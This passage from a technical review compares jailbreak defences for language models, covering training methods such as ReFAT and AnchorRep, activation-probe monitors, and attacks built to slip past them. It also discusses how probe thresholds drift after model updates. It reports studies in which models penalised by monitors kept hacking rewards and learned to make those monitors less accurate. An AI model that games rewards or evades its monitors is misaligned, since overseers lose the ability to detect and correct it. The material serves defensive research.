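| Llama-3-8B | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
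| Mistral-7B | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 92.8% → 18.8% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data also reduced the share of harmless requests that Mistral answered, to 88.4 per cent, but GCG still succeeded in 57.5 per cent of cases. The extra refusals therefore appear to come from the refusal examples, while the robustness appears to come from removing the direction. The figures for harmless requests may be somewhat too high, because the training data included 150 other examples from XSTest.

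ReFAT needs 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning. Two other methods need 11 times as many, and a third, which searches for GCG prompts during training, needs over 2,500 times as many. One of these three methods resisted GCG better than ReFAT on Llama, letting through 9.1 per cent of attacks, but was weaker than ReFAT against PAIR.

The attacks that still worked often made the model answer in another language or in slang. One got the model to write attack code with an apology in Italian. Yu and colleagues suspect that the instructions they used to calculate the direction were too uniform.

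### AnchorRep

Attackers can optimise a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then use it against another. Wertheizer and colleagues try to prevent this by making the defended model's hidden states less like those of a second model, the anchor. They measure the similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which prompts the two models place close together. It is 1 if the patterns match and 0 if they are unrelated. Training minimises a sum of five terms:

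loss = γ CKA + α refusal + β coherence + ε prediction + δ text

The CKA term separates the two models, usually on harmful prompts. The refusal term moves harmful prompts towards a refusal direction. The coherence term keeps hidden states near their original values, five times as strictly for harmless prompts as for harmful ones. The prediction term preserves the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and the optional text term trains the model on example refusals. The method used 30 harmful prompts and took at most half an hour on one graphics processor.

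After training, at most 1.1 per cent of GCG attacks transferred from other models succeeded against each of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Mistral-7B's rate before training was 36 per cent. None of the five produced gibberish, and their over-refusal rates on OR-Bench changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points. On another set of harmless requests, Vicuna-7B's refusal rate rose by 12.8 percentage points.

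AnchorRep also helped against attacks optimised on the defended model, lowering the attack success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack. But a method that rephrases the request still succeeded against Llama-3 in 42 per cent of cases, down from 50 per cent. Attacks on the input vectors succeeded in 40 to 88 per cent of cases on the two largest models.

The defended models sometimes gave fluent answers that described an invented device and had no usable content, which the researchers call "hollow compliance". The researchers checked the defended models' apparent jailbreaks by hand and did not count such answers. If they did not check the original models' answers in the same way, part of the measured improvement comes from the checking.

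The experiments give little evidence that separating the models is what stops attacks. When the researchers removed the CKA term in Mistral, the attacks still failed, but over-refusal rose by 32.4 points. Evidently the refusal terms were enough to stop the attacks, and the CKA term helped limit the refusal terms' side effects. But its effect was inconsistent, since a weak CKA term raised over-refusal by 76.4 points. Within a model family, attacks transferred more often between models with similar hidden states. Between families the correlation was negative, although transfer between families is what the method is meant to prevent.

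Only training that targeted the middle layer gave both low attack success and intact answers. Targeting a layer at 25 per cent of the depth produced gibberish in some models, targeting one at 62.5 per cent let more attacks through, and targeting several layers together did no better than targeting the middle one. A monitor can gain from reading many layers even if a training method works best with one, because reading a layer does not change it.

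### Gaps left by training and by monitoring

Training protects every copy of a model, including those that people run without a monitor, and none of the three training methods slows the model down. But training gives the operator no alarm, so nobody is notified if the defence fails. If the defence spoils the answer to a harmless question, no second stage can correct it. To adjust the defence, the operator has to train the model again rather than change a threshold.

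A monitor can pass doubtful cases on, and an operator can change its threshold or retrain it without touching the model, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier. But a monitor does not make the model itself safer. Anyone who gets past the monitor, or runs the model without it, can use the model as its safety training left it.

Monitoring and training can support each other. In Guan's experiment, blocking caught most of the answers that weakened safety training let through. Circuit breakers could also make monitoring easier, because hidden states often became much longer when the trained response began, and a monitor can measure their length.

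Combining a monitor with a model trained this way helps less if they fail on the same inputs. ReFAT left gaps in other languages and in slang, and probes also lose accuracy on languages and styles missing from their training data. An operator who uses both should test the monitor on the attacks that still get past the trained model, because those are the attacks the monitor will have to catch.

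## Attack, retraining and model updates

A fixed test set contains attacks written in advance, usually without knowledge of the monitor. An attacker who knows the monitor can revise a prompt after every failure and keep whatever works. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that compares hidden states with a refusal direction. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 83 per cent of attacks designed without considering the detector, but only 4 per cent of those designed with it in mind.

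### Attacks that succeed and go unnoticed

An attack harms the operator only if it draws a harmful answer and the monitor misses it. Zhang's group combines the two conditions in one measure:

joint rate = ASR × (1 − TPR)

With an attack success rate of 0.50 and a true positive rate of 0.85, 7.5 per cent of attempts both succeed and go unnoticed (0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075).

Multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attempts that go unflagged gives the exact rate of unflagged successes only if the monitor flags successful and failed attempts equally often. If 100 of 200 attempts succeed and 30 go unflagged, the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 30 failed, to 15 per cent, if all 30 succeeded. Testers can avoid the problem by counting the attempts that succeed without being flagged.

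A low joint rate also offers limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. At 7.5 per cent per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 54 per cent chance of at least one unnoticed success. They would also raise eight or nine alarms on average, and an operator who tracks accounts could act on those. But an attacker who practises on a private copy of an open-weight model raises no alarms that the operator can see.

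The table shows the results for attackers who knew the model's parameters and every part of the detector. Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

| Detector | Model | ASR | TPR | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four earlier detectors | Llama-2-7B | 67% | 11% | 60% |
| Average of four earlier detectors | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 0% | 88% |
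| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Llama-2-7B | 72% | 76% | 17% |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 85% | 13% |

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) has a large advantage over the earlier detectors, but the researchers who built it also designed the attacks on it. MTK's ranks change in jumps, so these attacks had to rely on approximations, and better ones could lower the 85 per cent. The sample may also have been small. In two of the three series of attacks on Llama-2, 17 of the 18 published detection rates are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that each is based on about 21 prompts. With that few prompts, a measured rate of 76 per cent could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 55 to 89 per cent.

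In a detailed test by Liu and colleagues, attackers with full knowledge of Sentinel, a classifier that combines several layers, succeeded in up to 58 per cent of cases. They succeeded in all cases against a version that read a single layer. These results do not support the paper's claim that Sentinel stays over 94 per cent accurate even when the attacker knows it completely. If success means that Sentinel classified a harmful prompt as harmless, it detected only 42 per cent of harmful prompts in the worst case, and its accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts could be at most 71 per cent. The 94 per cent figure may come from attacks that did not adapt to the monitor.

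### Whether more layers stop an informed attacker

Sentinel's results still favour reading several layers. Liu's group found that changes to a prompt that lowered the harm score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones, which made it hard to find a change that lowered it in every layer. A similar argument applies to HERALD, which summarises a prompt's scores across layers in seven features, because an attacker has to get several of them right at once.

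How hard a monitor is for an attacker to evade depends on how it combines the scores from its layers. If three layers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and the monitor averages them, the result is 0.4, which is below an alarm threshold of 0.5 despite the high first score. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any layer exceeds its threshold is harder to evade but raises more false alarms. If five layers each independently flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, together they flag 4.9 per cent.

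Even a complicated monitor is a fixed calculation, so someone who knows all of it can search for prompts that it scores as harmless. Monitoring more layers makes the search harder, but nobody has shown that it makes the search impossible. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) concede in *HERALD*, the slides of their conference talk, that an attacker who knows the learned directions could still evade the detector. The TrajGuard paper, which presents a monitor that follows hidden states while the model writes, likewise describes an attacker with full access as an open challenge. Neither source reports a test against such an attacker. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite published work showing that changes to hidden states can make monitors miss harmful behaviour.

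Reports should always state how much the attacker knew about the system alongside any robustness figure. The people who tried to break Anthropic's classifiers attacked the system from outside, so their results provide little evidence of how it would withstand an attacker who has its parameters. Even when the attacker's knowledge is stated, a detection rate measures only how well the monitor did against the attacks tried.

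### Thresholds after a model update

A monitor can also fail without an attacker, because a probe's direction and threshold are fitted to one set of model parameters. Fine-tuning changes those parameters, so the same prompt produces different hidden states and probe scores.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts average 0 and those of harmful prompts average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped distribution. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of the harmless prompts. If an update moves every score by the same amount and the threshold stays where it is, the rates change as follows:

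| Change in every score | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +0.7 | 5.2% | 92% | 0.983 |
| −0.7 | 0.1% | 49% | 0.983 |

AUROC stays the same in both cases, so it cannot reveal either failure.

Shire and Kim measured this effect on 16 public model updates. They trained a harmfulness probe on the older version of each model, set its threshold for an FPR of 1 per cent, and applied both unchanged to the newer version. Some examples:

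| Update | FPR, relative to before | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, before and after DPO | 1.05 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first example, the FPR rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher because the researchers averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data.) After the same update, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48 per cent of safe XSTest prompts, up from 5 per cent. In the second example, the monitor's detection rate halved, but an operator who tracked only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

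In the first part of the study, most updates turned a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of that part's nine tests. In the second part, most updates were between versions that already had chat training. The rate at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The two parts also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

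Safety training can disturb a safety monitor more than other training does. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions, the monitor's false positive rate at the worst layer reached 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it reached 21 times its target.

AUROC sometimes falls too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports 2,520 tests on two models with probes for harmfulness, high stakes, personal information and refusal. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method, and left about 14 per cent of the probes below 0.70. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a drop that large in at most 3.3 per cent of cases and left no probe below 0.70. Personal information probes were the most fragile and refusal probes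 the most stable.

None of the probes in Shire and Kim's 18 main tests had become stale by Duan's criteria. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of layers. Duan's figures cover six fixed depths, while Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer where each probe worked best. At other layers, Shire and Kim also found larger losses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also concludes that probes from base models can be reused on their successors. But according to Shire and Kim, on some successors those probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful, so a probe's threshold can stop working after an update even if the probe still ranks prompts well.

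### When to reset the threshold and when to refit

An operator can detect a shift by running a fixed set of reference prompts through every new version of the model. If 1,000 of them are harmless and the target false positive rate is 1 per cent, about ten should exceed the threshold, so a count of 25 clearly indicates a shift. With only 100 harmless prompts, the expected count is one, which is too low for the operator to notice a fall in the rate.

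In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, this count identified 94 per cent of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, whereas a check based on AUROC identified 2 per cent. The count also correctly cleared 89 per cent of the other cases. Harmless prompts do not test whether the monitor still catches harm, so the set should also contain labelled harmful prompts from every category that matters, as well as pseudo-malicious prompts.

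The results suggest the following routine:

1. Run the reference set after every fine-tuning, new model version or change to the input format. After quantisation, a smaller spot check may be enough.
2. If AUROC has held up but the FPR has moved, reset the threshold on the new scores of the harmless prompts.
3. If AUROC has fallen, refit the probe on the new model's hidden states, then reset the threshold.
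4. Measure the TPR again on the harmful prompts before relying on the monitor.

Resetting the threshold brought the FPR to within 2 per cent of its target, on average, in all nine tests in the first part of Shire and Kim's study, but a reset does not always restore detection. For the Mistral-7B chat model, the TPR was 40 per cent before the update and 35 per cent after the reset. The reference prompts also need careful labelling, because with 1,000 prompts the ten highest scores determine the threshold, and a few harmful prompts among them would raise it.

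Live traffic is a poor substitute for a reference set when resetting a monitor's threshold after a model update. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of flagged traffic constant across an update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1 to 5 per cent at the same time as the update, the method raised the threshold, and the true positive rate fell to between 21 and 32 per cent.

Retraining the probe usually works, since the updated model's hidden states still contain the information it needs. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, which keeps the old probe and runs the same prompts through both versions of the model to learn a mapping from the new hidden states to the old ones. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. In Shire and Kim's tests, however, one form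 of this mapping left the FPR too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, so the operator still has to reset the threshold. If the new model's hidden states have a different length, as with Gemma-3 after Gemma-2, the old probe no longer fits and the operator has to train a new one.

Both studies tested probes that read one layer. A monitor that combines layers can fail in more ways, because an update can shift each layer's scores differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) represents each hidden state by its angles to the hidden states of fixed anchor prompts, to make probes less sensitive to updates. A version that combines six layers reduced the change in AUROC after updates.

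A monitor can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because users and attackers change. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend refreshing MTK's reference prompts periodically.

### Training a model on its monitor's score

If a monitor can recognise harmful behaviour, a developer could penalise the model during training whenever the monitor's score is high. Researchers disagree about whether this removes the behaviour or only the internal signs that the monitor detects. If it removes only the signs, the model still behaves harmfully and the monitor can no longer detect when it does.

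*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested penalising models during reinforcement learning whenever a probe or a language-model judge detected reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in a task's scoring instead of solving the task. The models still consistently hacked the reward, and they learned to respond in ways that made the monitors less accurate. When probes were the monitors, the models' real performance ended slightly below its level before training.

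The same experiments also included simulated monitors that were less accurate but made random errors, and training against these worked better. A monitor's average accuracy therefore matters less here than whether its errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) makes the optimistic case, on the condition that the probe keeps changing. The method lets the model write answers, scores every token with a probe, and minimises

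loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

Here z is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful text, and drift measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original ones. The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or less. After each model update, the probe trains for a few more steps on the current hidden states of the same labelled examples.

Training against a fixed probe moved the model's hidden states across the probe's boundary but left its harmful behaviour largely intact. When the probe was continuously updated, harmful answers became much less frequent in two models that had lost their refusal training or never had any, and a third model became more honest. General abilities changed little. A language model not used in the training judged the answers, so the improvement is not just a lower probe score.

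However, the trained models rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but it doesn't show whether the model has become safer in general or has learned to misread certain requests.

After training, new probes could still separate harmful from harmless text about as well as in the original model. If the new probes learned from the same kind of labelled examples as the old ones, this result does not show that a probe would catch the trained model's own remaining misbehaviour.

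The two studies agree that a model can learn to get around a fixed probe. They differ in the pressure they put on the model. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, hacking earned reward, so the model gained by continuing it and hiding it. In the experiments with updated probes, nothing rewarded harmful answers. A decisive test would use continuously updated probes in a setting where misbehaviour pays. It would measure the behaviour with methods that had no part in the training, such as hidden checks of whether the model really solved the task. Then it would train new probes on the model's own good and bad answers. The possible outcomes are:

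| Misbehaviour after training | New probes detect it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Much rarer | Yes | Training removed most of the behaviour, and monitoring still works |
| Much rarer | No | Training removed most of the behaviour, but nobody can monitor the rest this way |
| As common as before | Yes | The model learned to get around the original probe only |
| As common as before | No | Training removed the sign and kept the behaviour |

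A low score on the monitor used in training does not show which of these outcomes occurred. The title of *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) makes the same point. A developer who trains on one monitor's score should therefore keep a second monitor, built from different data, out of training. Using the second monitor's score to choose between versions of the model would gradually make that monitor less reliable too, because it would favour versions that happen to escape detection.
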